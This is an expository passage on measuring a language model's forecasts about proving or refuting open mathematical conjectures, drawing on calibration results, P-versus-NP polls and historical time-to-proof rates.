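Different values of t can give the same forecast. If t is 0.95, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the forecast is 0.095 + 0.025, or 0.12, and it is also 0.12 if t is 0.5 and a and b are both 0.12. The model forecast a 0.85 chance of settling the conjecture that, among pentagonal drumheads of equal area, the regular one has the lowest note. That figure does not show how much of the probability was for a proof and how much for a refutation.

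The two terms resemble the prices of the bets behind Weatherson's axioms, which pay only when somebody establishes the answer. A bet that the language model will prove the conjecture is worth t × a, a bet that it will refute the conjecture is worth (1 − t) × b, and the forecast is the sum. In the three-state Kripke model, this sum is the credence in "p or not p", and the remaining weight is on inquiry that ends without an answer. The language model's forecasts gave that outcome an average probability of 0.383, but it occurred in 0.897 of cases. The language model was therefore overconfident about its own research, though its credences about which conjectures were true might still have been well calibrated.

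Credence in truth matters because it guides the search for proofs. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) explains that a mathematician who wants to prove B and notices that A implies B must judge whether A is likely to be true before she spends time trying to prove A.

Surveys have asked researchers separately whether a conjecture is true and when it will be settled. William Gasarch polled them on whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to *Guess Which Way?* (2024), the share who thought that P and NP differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019. Gasarch's own post on the last poll, *And the winner is Harambe!* (2019), gives about 80%, and 99% among people he judged to have thought about it a lot. These are shares of respondents, not credences, and nobody can score them until the question is settled. Some predictions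 of when that will happen can already be checked. In the first poll, Gasarch (2002) also asked when an answer would come, and 17 of the 79 people who replied expected one by 2019, but the question was still open then.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) used a rate of about 1% a year for the proof of well-known conjectures, but warned that their catalogue probably missed many that took only years or a few decades to prove. At that rate, 87 conjectures would yield less than one proof a year on average. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine in three weeks, which was far fewer than it had forecast but many more than the historical rate would predict, although its problems were less famous.

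No published study appears to have scored a language model's credence in the truth of open conjectures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) contains the nearest test, in which models are asked to prove a false statement and a judge records whether they notice that it is false. The models do not have to state a probability, and the testers already know that the statement is false.

Credences in the truth of conjectures would be difficult to score, because only settled conjectures have known outcomes. If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had stated such credences, they could have been scored on at most 12 of the 87 problems, nine that it solved and three that others did. Settled conjectures may also be unrepresentative. In the first attempt by Jenne and colleagues, the model proposed 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs, but in the third, on the conjectures that had remained unsolved longest, it proposed 6 counterexamples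 and 11 proofs. If false conjectures tend to be settled sooner, an early score will make a model that assigns high credence to most conjectures look more overconfident than it is. Adamczewski also notes that the axioms could neither prove nor refute a conjecture in his test, in which case no proof would ever settle it and the credence could not be scored.
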